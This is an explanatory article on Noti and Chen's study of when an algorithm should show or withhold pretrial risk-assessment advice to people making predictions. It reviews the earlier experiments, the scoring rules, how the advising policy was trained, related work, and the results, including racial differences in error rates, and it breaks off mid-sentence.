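# Gali Noti and Yiling Chen on Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers

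## The earlier experiments that raised the question of when to advise

Courts, hospitals and lenders increasingly use algorithms to advise the people who make their decisions, and the usual practice is to show the advice in every case. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), a paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientists Gali Noti and Yiling Chen asked when an algorithm should give advice. They designed a system that first takes the person's own prediction, then shows or withholds its advice depending on the case. Noti took her doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and worked with Chen at Harvard before moving to Cornell, according to Schmidt Sciences' page *Gali Noti*. Chen is a professor of computer science at Harvard whose research spans artificial intelligence and the social sciences, according to the Berkman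 Klein Center's page *Yiling Chen*.

The question of when to advise came out of three experiments that Chen ran with Ben Green between 2018 and 2020. Noti and Chen took their task, data and main point of comparison from that work.

### The pretrial task and the risk assessment

After an arrest in the United States, a court either holds the defendant in jail until trial or releases them with an obligation to return. The judge has to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released. Many courts now give judges a risk assessment. In these experiments, this assessment is the advice, and it consists of an algorithm's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial.

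To build their model, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, started from a US Department of Justice dataset on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large counties. They kept only the black and white defendants whom courts had released before trial, since only released defendants could violate the terms of release. This left 47,141 people, of whom 29.8% missed court, were arrested again before trial, or both. The drawback is that the model was trained without any defendants who stayed in jail.

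The model uses gradient boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors the earlier ones left. It has five inputs: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and any previous failure to appear in court. Green and Chen left out race and gender, as developers of such tools commonly do.

The model's AUC, or area under the curve, is about 0.67. This means that if one defendant is picked at random from those who violated their terms and another from those who did not, the model gives the violator the higher risk about two times in three. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The model's accuracy is modest, but Green and Chen wanted a typical tool, and they judged it comparable in accuracy to COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, two risk assessments used in American courts.

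Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made the predictions rather than judges. Each worker read a series of short defendant profiles, which gave the model's five inputs plus race and gender, and estimated the risk of a violation in steps of 10%. The experimenters rounded the algorithm's estimates to the same steps.

### How the experiments score predictions and advice

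Every defendant in the data either violated the terms of release (outcome 1) or did not (outcome 0). Green and Chen paid participants partly by the quadratic score, also known as the Brier score:

quadratic score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

With squared error, a prediction of 30% for a defendant who commits no violation scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The linear score, 1 − |prediction − outcome|, gives the same prediction 0.70.

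The quadratic and linear scores create different incentives. If a participant believes that a defendant has a 30% chance of violating, the quadratic score gives an average of 0.79 for answering 30% and 0.70 for answering 0%, which rewards the honest answer. The linear score gives an average of 0.58 for the honest answer and 0.70 for the extreme one. A person paid by the linear score should therefore round every estimate to 0% or 100%, and a person who already does so will score higher on it than a careful forecaster.

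Gain places a group's average score on a scale between unaided people and the algorithm:

gain = (group's score − unaided score) / (algorithm's score − unaided score)

If unaided people average 0.75, the algorithm 0.80 and an advised group 0.78, the advised group's gain is 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6. Gain makes small differences easier to see but also makes them look large, as in this example, where a gain of 0.6 is an improvement of 0.03 points.

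Advice influence measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

advice influence = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (advice − initial prediction)

Someone who starts at 20%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, an influence of 0.25. When participants made no initial prediction, Green and Chen used the average prediction of unaided participants for the same defendant as the starting point. They dropped cases where the starting point and the advice were less than 5 percentage points apart, because dividing by such a small gap gives unreliable numbers.

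### Advice helped, but people could not judge it

In their first study, in June 2018, Green and Chen randomly split 554 participants into a group that saw only the defendants' profiles and a group that also saw the risk assessment. Each participant judged 25 defendants. The unaided group averaged a quadratic score of 0.756 and the advised group 0.786, while the algorithm alone scored 0.807. Advice closed a little under 60% of the gap between the unaided group and the algorithm. Most advised participants would have done better by copying the algorithm, since 64.1% scored below it on their own set of defendants and 23.7% scored above it.

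Participants were poor judges of both their own performance and the algorithm's. Those who reported more confidence in their predictions did slightly worse. Participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how it had performed on the defendants they saw, even though its average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants. They could, however, tell roughly how much the advice had influenced them.

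The advice also affected predictions differently by race, which shows that people's use of an algorithm can widen a racial gap even if race is not one of its inputs. When the risk assessment was lower than the unaided group's average, it pulled predictions down about equally for black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). Part of this difference was tied directly to race, and part to prior convictions, which were more common among the black defendants. The algorithm had already counted those convictions, so participants in effect counted them twice.

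### Six ways of giving advice

The problem may have been how people responded to the advice. Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* set out three principles for people who work with an algorithm. They should predict more accurately with it than without it (accuracy). They should be able to judge their own performance and the algorithm's, and rely on the algorithm accordingly (reliability). They should also respond to it without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes (fairness).

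The experiment tested these principles on 1,156 participants in the pretrial setting and 732 in a parallel setting about loan defaults. Each participant judged 40 cases under one of six conditions:

- Baseline: the profile alone, with no advice.
- RA Prediction: the profile together with the risk assessment.
- Default: the same, with the algorithm's number already filled in as the answer.
- Update: the participant predicts alone, then sees the risk assessment and may revise.
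- Explanation: the risk assessment, with a note on which features raised or lowered it.
- Feedback: the risk assessment, and after each prediction the true outcome of the case.

The Update condition did best. In the pretrial setting it reached a gain of 0.603, against 0.464 for showing the risk assessment alongside the profile. The raw scores were 0.782 and 0.774, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), though the ordering was the same in the loan setting. Feedback did worst, with a gain of 0.011. After seeing a first outcome, which could only be yes or no, many participants began giving extreme answers, which the quadratic score penalizes heavily.

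Of the 300 defendants in the pool, 32.3% violated their terms. A participant who ignored every profile and answered 30% each time would have averaged a score of about 0.78, well above the Baseline group's 0.750 and level with Update. Much of the advice's benefit may have come from moderating badly exaggerated estimates, which does not require telling defendants apart especially well.

Update participants also predicted better than Baseline participants before they saw any advice on the case, which was less expected. Their initial predictions averaged 0.772, against 0.750 in Baseline, although both groups had only the same kind of profile to go on. Green and Chen attributed the difference to training, in that seeing the algorithm's number on earlier cases taught people to predict better on later ones. The initial predictions did improve over the 40 cases, which fits that account. If it is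 right, roughly two thirds of Update's advantage over Baseline came from what people had learned on earlier cases, and the rest from the advice on the current one.

Every condition showed some racial disparity, and Update showed the least. Among participants who simply saw the risk assessment, predictions relative to that assessment were on average 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. In Update, the gap was 0.6 points.

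### Why the failure of reliability matters most

No condition met the reliability principle. Participants' confidence did not rise with their accuracy in any condition, and in the Update condition, those who rated the algorithm as more accurate had, on average, seen it perform worse. Participants also did not rely on the advice more when it was good. In the pretrial setting, they relied on it less when it was good in three of the five conditions with advice, and the other two, Update and Default, showed no relation between reliance and the quality of the advice.

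Participants in five of the six conditions never learned how their cases turned out, so they had nothing to go on when judging their own performance or the algorithm's. The Feedback group saw every outcome but was no better at judging either. The experiments leave open whether forty cases are too few to learn from and whether a judge with years of experience would do better.

The finding matters because the argument for leaving the final decision to a person depends on that person's ability to judge the advice. Someone who can overrule an algorithm improves on it only if they overrule it mostly when it is wrong. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on such judgment in *State v. Loomis*, where it allowed the use of COMPAS on the understanding that judges would receive a notice of its limits and exercise discretion over each score. If people cannot tell good advice from bad, they will reject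 some good advice and follow some errors. Better explanations or a more convenient display do not obviously help, since Green and Chen tried several and the failure persisted. Showing advice in every case requires people to decide when to use it, which these participants could not do.

Better predictions do not guarantee better decisions either. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) randomly assigned 2,140 participants to pretrial cases or government home-improvement loans, with or without a risk assessment. Some participants predicted risk and others made decisions. Green and Chen used the predictions to estimate how much risk the deciders perceived, and compared decisions at the same perceived risk. The risk assessment made people more cautious with loans. For an applicant with a perceived risk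 of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. In simulations, this shift alone raised the rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points, which cancelled the benefit of the more accurate predictions. Noti and Chen's experiment asks participants only for predictions, so it cannot detect such a change.

### What Noti and Chen found in the old data

Participants in the Update condition predict once before seeing the algorithm's advice and once after, so the data show how the advice changed each prediction. Noti and Chen reexamined the second study's data to measure this. In 66% of cases the person's initial prediction was at least as accurate as the algorithm's, and in 36% it was strictly better. In 32% of the cases where it was strictly better, seeing the advice made the person's prediction worse.

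Multiplying these rates shows that in between 11% and 12% of all cases, the person had the better number and the advice drew them away from it. A system that always shows its advice builds in this harm, and the evidence above suggests that people are poorly placed to prevent it.

These percentages probably overstate how much people know that the algorithm does not. A prediction counts as more accurate here if it is closer to the actual outcome, which is partly luck. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, a person's prediction of 10% is a worse estimate than the algorithm's 30%, but it counts as more accurate in the seven cases out of ten where the defendant commits no violation. Some of the 36% must be cases like this, which no system could have identified in advance. Selective advice can exploit only the rest, where something visible beforehand, such as the defendant's profile or the person's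 initial prediction, indicates that the person is likely to do well alone.

Noti and Chen kept the Justice Department data, the risk assessment and the prediction task, with the Update condition as the baseline to beat. In the earlier experiments, participants saw the algorithm's number every time and had to judge for themselves how useful it was. Noti and Chen instead gave that judgment to an advising policy, a rule learned from data on earlier participants, which is applied after the initial prediction and before the person sees any advice.

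## How the system decides whether to give advice

In Noti and Chen's experiment each participant judged 50 defendants, one at a time, and every case followed the same steps.

### One defendant, step by step

A sample profile in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* describes a 35-year-old black man arrested for a property crime. He has ten prior arrests and three prior convictions, and he has never failed to appear in court. With invented predictions, his case could run like this:

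1. The participant reads the profile and enters an initial prediction of 60%.
2. The algorithm computes a risk assessment of 40% from the same profile, leaving out race and gender.
3. The advising policy takes in the profile, the risk assessment and the initial prediction, and either shows the 40% or withholds it.
4. If the policy withholds the advice, 60% becomes the final prediction and the next defendant appears. If it shows the advice, a message tells the participant that the current prediction is "likely to have high error" and advises improving it to 40%.
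5. A participant who sees the message can accept 40%, keep 60% or enter any other value, and that becomes the final prediction.

Participants make their prediction before the policy decides whether to advise, so withholding advice cannot change the prediction for the current defendant, though it may affect later ones. When the policy does advise, the message includes both the algorithm's number and a warning that the participant's own prediction is probably poor. Participants in the Update condition saw the number without that warning.

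The only information the policy has about the person is their initial prediction. It has no measure of their confidence, their accuracy so far or their response to earlier advice, though Noti and Chen suggest all three as possible additions.

### Why the policy cannot change the advice

Noti and Chen kept the risk assessment separate from the policy that decides when to show it, for two reasons. If a single model had learned to display whatever number led to the best final prediction, they could not have told how much of any improvement came from the timing of the advice. A single model might also learn to distort the advice. For example, if a person always moves halfway towards the number they see, the system should display 20% to bring them from 60% to its actual estimate of 40%. Noti and Chen's risk assessment was trained only for accuracy, and the policy can only show it or hold it back.

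Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, took the opposite approach. Their model uses an adherence level between 0 and 1 to represent how closely a decision maker follows the recommendations instead of their usual practice. It then finds the recommendations that give the best results given that level of adherence. When adherence is low, the best advice can differ from the best decision. In a courtroom, that would mean giving judges risk scores that might not match the defendants' estimated risk.

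### Training the policy

To teach the policy when advice would help, Noti and Chen used predictions that people had made without it in Green and Chen's first study. In that study, 250 unaided participants each judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500, giving 6,250 predictions. Noti and Chen gave each prediction a label for the policy to learn. The label was 1, for "advise", if the risk assessment was closer to the outcome than the person's prediction, and 0 if it was equally close or further away. The risk assessment was closer in 33.31% of cases.

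Noti and Chen then enlarged the dataset in two steps. First, they made six copies of each defendant with the age shifted by up to three years, dropping copies that fell below the minimum age. They had checked that these small age changes barely affected people's predictions. This produced 40,529 predictions on 3,251 real and simulated defendants. Second, they drew simulated predictions for each of these defendants from a smoothed version of people's actual predictions, which doubled the total to 81,058.

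Noti and Chen trained a random forest on these examples. It consists of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the examples, and each question uses an input from a random subset, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. Averaging their outputs gives a score between 0 and 1. Noti and Chen set the threshold for advising at 0.42 because the policy then advised in 33.3% of the training cases, the same share in which the algorithm had been closer. Matching that share does not ensure that the policy advises in the right cases.

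The enlarged dataset contains less information than its size suggests because it draws on the outcomes of only 500 real defendants. Each defendant accounts for an average of about 162 examples, many of them nearly identical. Noti and Chen chose the forest's settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the examples and tests it on the rest. If examples based on the same defendant appeared in both the training and test sets, the test would be too easy, and the paper describes no step to prevent this. The live experiment avoids the problem because it used new participants and new defendants.

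### What the label rewards

The label has a consequence that *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* does not discuss. Every outcome is either 0 or 1, and every prediction lies between them. If the defendant commits no violation, the lower of two predictions is always closer to the outcome, and if the defendant does violate, the higher one is. The label therefore depends only on the direction of the correction and the outcome:

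| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's estimate is lower than the person's | 1 (advise) | 0 (stay silent) |
| Algorithm's estimate is higher than the person's | 0 (stay silent) | 1 (advise) |

The label does not depend on the size of the correction, so a change from 60% to 50% gets the same label as a change from 60% to 10%.

Let *r* be the probability of a violation, given the policy's inputs. A downward correction has the label 1 with probability 1 − *r*, and an upward correction has it with probability *r*. If the forest estimates these probabilities well, a threshold of 0.42 means the policy shows downward corrections when *r* is below 58% and upward corrections when *r* is above 42%. Only about 30% of defendants violate their terms, so *r* is probably below 42% for most of them. For those defendants, the policy should show the algorithm's estimate when it is lower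 than the person's and withhold it when it is higher.

In the example above, if the true risk is 40%, the system should show the advice to a participant who starts at 60% but not to one who starts at 20%, although both are wrong by 20 points.

Judging from the label, the trained policy probably mostly lowers predictions, but Noti and Chen do not report how often it advised in each direction. Counting predictions above 30% as high risk, they found that participants with the trained policy wrongly rated 22.9% of the defendants who committed no violation as high risk, against 38.0% in the Update condition. These participants also missed 51.4% of the defendants who did commit a violation, against 41.8%. A policy that mostly lowers predictions would produce this pattern, but it does not prove that the policy worked this way.

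If the inference is right, separating the policy from the risk assessment gives less protection against steering than it seems to. Participants see the algorithm's unaltered estimates, but mainly those that are lower than their own, so their predictions will end up lower overall than if they saw every estimate.

### Closer in hindsight or better on average

The label also depends on whose prediction turned out closer to the outcome, which is partly luck, as in the old data. If the true risk is 30%, a person's prediction of 20% will usually turn out closer than the algorithm's 30%, but its expected quadratic score is lower, at 0.78 against 0.79. The person's prediction loses few points when the defendant complies, but many more in the rarer case of a violation. A policy that had learned the label perfectly would still withhold the better estimate here. More data would not help, because the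 problem is what the policy is trained to predict.

Under the quadratic score, the better of two predictions is the one nearer to the true risk. Moving from 20% to 30% therefore helps whenever the true risk is above 25%, the midpoint between them. The policy should show that correction only when the risk is above about 42%, so between 25% and 42% it withholds advice that would improve the expected score. It can also show advice that would worsen the expected score. Moving from 40% to 30% helps only if the true risk is below 35%, but the policy should show that correction for any risk up to 58%.

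The linear score, by contrast, largely agrees with the label, because the lower prediction has the higher expected score whenever the true risk is below 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, a policy that predicted the label perfectly would show exactly the corrections that raise the expected linear score. Noti and Chen paid participants by the quadratic score, so the policy was trained on a somewhat different measure from the one that determined participants' pay. They could have reduced the mismatch by training the policy to predict how much the advice would change the quadratic score, which would have given more weight to large corrections.

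A similar problem arises in research on measuring reliance on AI. Studies commonly call reliance appropriate when people follow an AI's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argued that this standard lacks a sound statistical basis. They instead compare people with a rational decision maker who has the same information and follows whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff. This decision maker will sometimes rightly follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues do not discuss Noti and Chen's policy, but by their standard its label is mistaken to rate advice by how it turned out rather than by its expected payoff. However, their framework only covers choices between two recommendations, not cases where people settle on a number in between.

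The same framework also supports the case for an advising policy. Guo and colleagues separate the points people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from those they lose by following it in the wrong cases. When they reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, nearly all the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases. In another experiment, on predicting rearrest, people who made their own prediction first followed the AI at closer to the right rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Asking for an initial prediction therefore does not solve the problem of choosing the right cases, which Noti and Chen's policy is meant to address.

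The first of two replies to the criticism of the label is that the algorithm's estimate may not be the true risk. People may notice something in a profile that the algorithm misses, and then their low initial prediction is evidence of low risk. If only 18% of defendants violate when the algorithm estimates 30% and the person predicts 20%, withholding the advice is correct by either score. The policy can learn such patterns because the initial prediction is one of its inputs. How often they occur is an empirical question that the label cannot settle.

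The second reply is that, as Noti and Chen suspected, people may discount advice they always see, much as computer users stop noticing security warnings. If so, showing every useful correction would achieve less than the expected scores indicate. This is a good argument for advising less often, but not for this particular label, because a policy that ranked cases by expected improvement could advise just as rarely.

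### Learning to defer and adherence-aware advice

Responsive advising resembles an older approach called learning to defer, in which an algorithm makes most decisions and hands the rest to people. In pretrial release, such a system might decide the routine cases and send the others to a judge. In Noti and Chen's design, the person predicts the outcome of every case and always makes the final decision. This saves no human labour, and the advice helps only if the person acts on it.

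Learning to defer cannot be used where a person must make the final decision. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, add that dividing up the cases may waste information, since neither side draws on what the other knows. Their solution is to simplify the advice and show it every time. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or reject applications, and gave some the AI's full risk score and others only a yes-or-no signal of whether the score was above 50%. Specialists with the simpler signal were 4 percentage points more accurate than those with the full score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. But in this experiment the specialists' own judgement added no information beyond the AI's score. The result therefore does not show how well a simplified signal works when people have useful knowledge of their own, which is the situation responsive advising is designed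 for.

Noti and Chen's label also doesn't account for whether the person will follow the advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Guanting Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes this in a model of sequential decisions. At each step, the machine can recommend an action or give no advice. The person follows a recommendation with a probability that depends on the situation and the action, and otherwise acts as they usually would. The machine learns these probabilities from experience.

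The model can also include a fixed penalty for each piece of advice. The system then gives advice only if the value of advising now, and optimally afterward, exceeds the value of giving no advice now or later by at least that penalty. It therefore tends not to advise an expert who already performs well, or someone who is unlikely to follow the advice.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated players of a game in which a bird collects stars and avoids walls. With the penalty for giving advice set at 0.3 of a star, a player programmed to chase stars received almost no advice in the first stretch, which had many stars and hardly any walls. A player programmed to avoid walls received little advice in the stretch that was mostly walls. Unlike Noti and Chen's label, the method accounts for both the value of advice and the chance that people follow it. But the simulated players had fixed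 habits, whereas Noti and Chen tested their policy on people, whose habits can change in response to the advice.

### How people respond when advice is missing

Two later experiments examined how people respond when an AI sometimes withholds its advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six more with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. The AI showed 125 clinicians every score. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the true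 diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so the policy was nearly ideal, but no hospital could use it in practice.

The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding. A missed treatment is a case where the clinician did not treat a patient who had the condition, and an unnecessary treatment is one where the clinician treated a patient who did not have it.

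| | No AI | All predictions shown | Marked predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it. The evidence for an overall benefit is weaker, because they report no significance test for the difference between 55% and 50%. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue may have affected that comparison.

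The study of clinicians challenges a common assumption in simulations of selective advice, that people who receive no advice act as if there were no AI. Noti and Chen's design is less exposed to this problem because their participants made their predictions before learning whether the AI would give advice, whereas the clinicians knew before they answered that it would give none.

Withholding advice may still change how people treat the next piece of advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. As in Noti and Chen's experiment, participants gave their own answer first. The AI advised one group on every decision but gave the other group no advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, although participants had read that it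 would advise when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice of the same quality on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

The effect depended on how participants rated their own financial skills. Among the roughly 30% with the highest self-ratings, 53.3% of recommendations led to a switch when the AI was sometimes silent, compared with 38.2% when it always advised. Among the rest, 68.1% led to a switch when the AI was sometimes silent and 73.4% when it always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-rated experts who always received advice accepted less of it as the experiment went on. Occasional silence seems to have prevented that decline, but it did not make them more receptive to advice than they were at the start.

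The experiment withheld advice at random, so it isolates the effect of getting advice less often and does not test whether a policy can pick the right moments to give it. It does suggest that the same pattern of withholding advice can suit some people better than others. Noti and Chen's policy cannot adjust for these differences, because when two people enter the same initial prediction for the same defendant, it always advises both or neither.

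## Whether selective advice made predictions more accurate

Noti and Chen tested their policy on 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers, who each made predictions about 50 defendants, 54,800 predictions in total. The defendants came from the pool of 300 in Green and Chen's second study, and none had appeared in the training data for the risk assessment or the policy. As in that study, participants' pay depended partly on their quadratic score.

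### The five conditions

Noti and Chen randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions:

- No Advice (258 people): the participant predicts alone throughout.
- Update (220 people): the risk assessment appears after every initial prediction, as in the condition that did best in 2019.
- Random (200 people): the risk assessment appears in about a third of cases, chosen at random.
- Learned (218 people): the trained policy decides when the risk assessment appears.
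- Omniscient (200 people): the risk assessment appears exactly when it is closer to the true outcome than the participant's initial prediction.

The comparison between Learned and Update matters most in practice, because the policy would replace Update. But participants in Learned saw less advice than those in Update, saw it at selected moments, and saw it with a warning that their own prediction was probably poor. Random helps to separate the first two differences, because its participants got nearly as much advice as those in Learned, but at moments unrelated to their need for it.

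### How often the policy chose the right moment

Noti and Chen counted a decision about whether to advise as correct if it matched the training label, which was to advise only when the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's. The trained policy was correct in 74.1% of cases, compared with 58.4% for random advising. Always advising was correct in 42.0% of the Update cases, and never advising was correct in 52.5% of the No Advice cases.

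Comparing these figures across conditions overstates the policy's benefit, because participants' initial predictions were not equally good in every condition. In the Learned condition, the initial prediction was at least as close as the algorithm's in 62.5% of cases. A policy that never advised these participants would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than the trained policy.

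The figure for Random is also higher than it should be. The algorithm was closer in 43% of that group's cases, so advising in a random third of them should have been right only about 52% of the time. The difference may come from cases where the participant had already entered the algorithm's number. If the system showed no advice in those cases, that choice would always have counted as right.

In Learned, the algorithm was closer in 37.5% of cases and the policy advised in 37.0%. Together with the 74.1% accuracy, these rates imply that the algorithm was closer in about two thirds of the cases where the policy advised. The policy also gave no advice in about a third of the cases where the algorithm was closer. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because of chance.

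### A small improvement over constant advice

The table gives the average scores from *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. The gains are calculated from those averages, using the algorithm's score on the defendants each group saw.

| | Quadratic score | Linear score | Gain (quadratic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Advice | 0.719 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Random | 0.755 | 0.578 | 0.44 |
| Update | 0.770 | 0.578 | 0.61 |
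| Learned | 0.781 | 0.622 | 0.76 |
| Omniscient | 0.825 | 0.653 | 1.26 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | 1 |

Update's gain of 0.61 is close to the 0.603 that Green and Chen measured in 2019. Raw scores were lower this time, at 0.719 for unaided participants compared with 0.750 in 2019, but constant advice closed about the same share of the gap. The baseline for Learned therefore performed as expected.

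Participants in the Learned condition scored 0.011 higher on the quadratic score than those in the Update condition. The difference is statistically significant, but the published margins of error imply a range of about 0.002 to 0.020. Green and Chen offered five cents per prediction for a perfect score. At that rate, an extra 0.011 would earn a participant less than three cents over 50 cases.

The comparison with Random is more favourable to the policy. Learned scored 0.026 higher on the quadratic score, although both groups saw advice in roughly a third of cases, so the choice of cases affected accuracy. Random also scored below Update, which shows that giving less advice was not enough to improve predictions.

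Learned's lead over Update was 0.044 on the linear score, four times its lead on the quadratic score. This is to be expected, since the label used to train the policy favours largely the same corrections as the linear score does.

A later project by Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Maja Malaya supports the general idea with a different task. Their system, described in AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, decides case by case whether to show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. It takes into account the person's skill, their enjoyment of analytical thinking, and the AI's confidence. In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. Those who used the version trained for accuracy chose better than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Because the system varied the kind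 of help as well as its timing, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from withholding answers.

### Whether people drew level with the algorithm

Noti and Chen concluded that participants with the trained policy (Learned) performed on par with the algorithm. That would be notable, since people who receive an algorithm's advice usually do worse than the algorithm alone. But the conclusion rests on two scores, and they did better than the algorithm on the linear score (0.622 vs. 0.603) but worse on the quadratic score (0.781 vs. 0.801).

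Noti and Chen point out that the algorithm has an advantage on the quadratic score because it was trained on it. But participants were also paid by the quadratic score, so it is a fairer measure of how well they did their task than the linear score. The linear score also rewards extreme answers, and Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that when an event has a 50% chance of happening, every prediction from 0% to 100% has the same expected absolute error.

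Of the 300 defendants in the pool, 32.3% violated their terms. The next table shows what someone would score by giving every defendant the same answer, whatever their profile. These scores follow from the violation rate and are not results of the experiment.

| Answer given for every defendant | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| 10% | 0.732 | 0.642 |
| 20% | 0.766 | 0.606 |
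| 30% | 0.781 | 0.571 |

Answering 0% every time gives a linear score of about 0.68, which is higher than the scores of the algorithm, Learned and even Omniscient, whose advice depended on the true outcomes. A higher linear score than the algorithm's is therefore weak evidence of good forecasting.

Answering 30% every time gives a quadratic score of 0.781, the same as in the Learned condition. As in the 2019 experiment, much of the benefit of advice could have come from moderating exaggerated estimates.

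The predictions in Learned still have some value, since a constant answer cannot rank defendants and so cannot help a court decide whom to release. Hoessly also warns against dismissing a model because it scores about the same as a constant answer at the average rate. If most people's true risks are close to the average, even predictions that match those risks exactly will score only slightly better. The algorithm itself scores only 0.02 above the constant answer on this scale.

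The two scores together give a better test. A person with no information about which defendants would violate their terms would have to give answers averaging about 15% to match Learned's linear score of 0.622. The best quadratic score possible with that average is about 0.75, well below Learned's 0.781. The predictions in Learned must therefore have contained information about who would violate.

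Update fails this test, because someone who answered 28% for every defendant would match its linear score of 0.578 and slightly beat its quadratic score (0.78 against 0.770). Participants in Update could still tell defendants apart to some degree. They predicted a risk above 30% for 58% of the defendants who violated and for 38% of those who did not. Their average scores were low because many of their estimates were too far from the true risk. On this evidence, the trained policy improved on constant advice by more than the 0.011 difference suggests, although its participants were still less accurate than the algorithm.

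### Why Omniscient is not a reachable target

Noti and Chen treat Omniscient as an upper bound on what a better-trained policy could achieve. They take its lead over Learned (0.825 against 0.781) as a sign that larger datasets or more advanced methods could improve results further. Some improvement is probably possible, but less than the full gap between the two.

Omniscient shows advice only when the algorithm's estimate is closer to the outcome than the participant's prediction, so the advice reveals the outcome. Advice below the prediction means the defendant committed no violation, and advice above it means the defendant committed one. A participant who knew this rule could answer 0% or 100% and get a perfect score in every case with advice. Participants never learned the outcomes, so they had little chance of discovering the pattern, but they could benefit from it without noticing.

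Suppose that a defendant's true risk is 30%, the algorithm estimates 30% and the participant starts at 50%. If the defendant commits no violation, Omniscient shows the algorithm's estimate, and a participant who adopts it scores 0.91. If the defendant commits a violation, Omniscient shows nothing, and the participant's 50% scores 0.75. The average is 0.862. Always answering 30%, the best possible forecast without knowing the outcome, would average only 0.79. Omniscient does better because it uses the outcome to decide whether to show the algorithm's estimate.

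No amount of training data can give a policy this ability. A fairer ceiling would be the expected score of the rational decision maker that Guo and colleagues use as their standard. In the example, that score is 0.79. Noti and Chen don't report it for their experiment, so we don't know how much better a policy could do.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed violations

Noti and Chen used the 30% cut-off for high risk to examine which kinds of mistake people made, since average scores do not show this. They chose 30% because it maximised the F-score, which balances finding violators against wrongly flagging others.

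Participants in Learned rated a smaller share of non-violators as high risk (false positives) than participants in Update did, but a larger share of violators as low risk (false negatives). Among 1,000 defendants with the pool's violation rate, participants in Learned would wrongly rate about 155 as high risk, compared with 258 in Update, and about 166 as low risk, compared with 135.

Learned produces about 103 fewer false alarms but 31 more missed violations. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs jailing people needlessly against new crimes.

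The trained policy would produce this pattern if it withheld most upward corrections, as its label suggests. The Random condition gives this explanation some support. Its participants also saw advice in about a third of cases, but the system favoured neither direction. Their false-positive rate was 39.4% and their false-negative rate 43.6%, both close to Update's. The shift in Learned therefore seems to come from which advice the policy showed, not simply how little. Counting the upward and downward corrections that participants received would test the explanation directly.

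### How the errors differed by race

The shift was not the same for black and white defendants:

| | Learned | Update |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, black defendants | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| False-positive rate, white defendants | 13.2% | 29.7% |
| False-negative rate, black defendants | 49.8% | 38.6% |
| False-negative rate, white defendants | 54.8% | 51.3% |

False positives fell substantially for both groups. Missed violations rose by only 3.5 percentage points for white defendants, but by 11.2 points for black defendants, nearly as much as false positives fell for that group. At this cut-off, Learned made participants much better at distinguishing violators from non-violators among white defendants, but only slightly better among black defendants.

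One possible reason is that the black defendants in the pool had a higher recorded violation rate than the white defendants (39.9% versus 21.3%). More of them may have had risks between 30% and 42%, where the policy should withhold an upward correction even though it would often be useful. Noti and Chen do not test this explanation.

Participants in every condition made harsher errors about black defendants. They were more likely to rate black non-violators as high risk and white violators as low risk. Noti and Chen combined the two gaps into one measure, called classification disparity:

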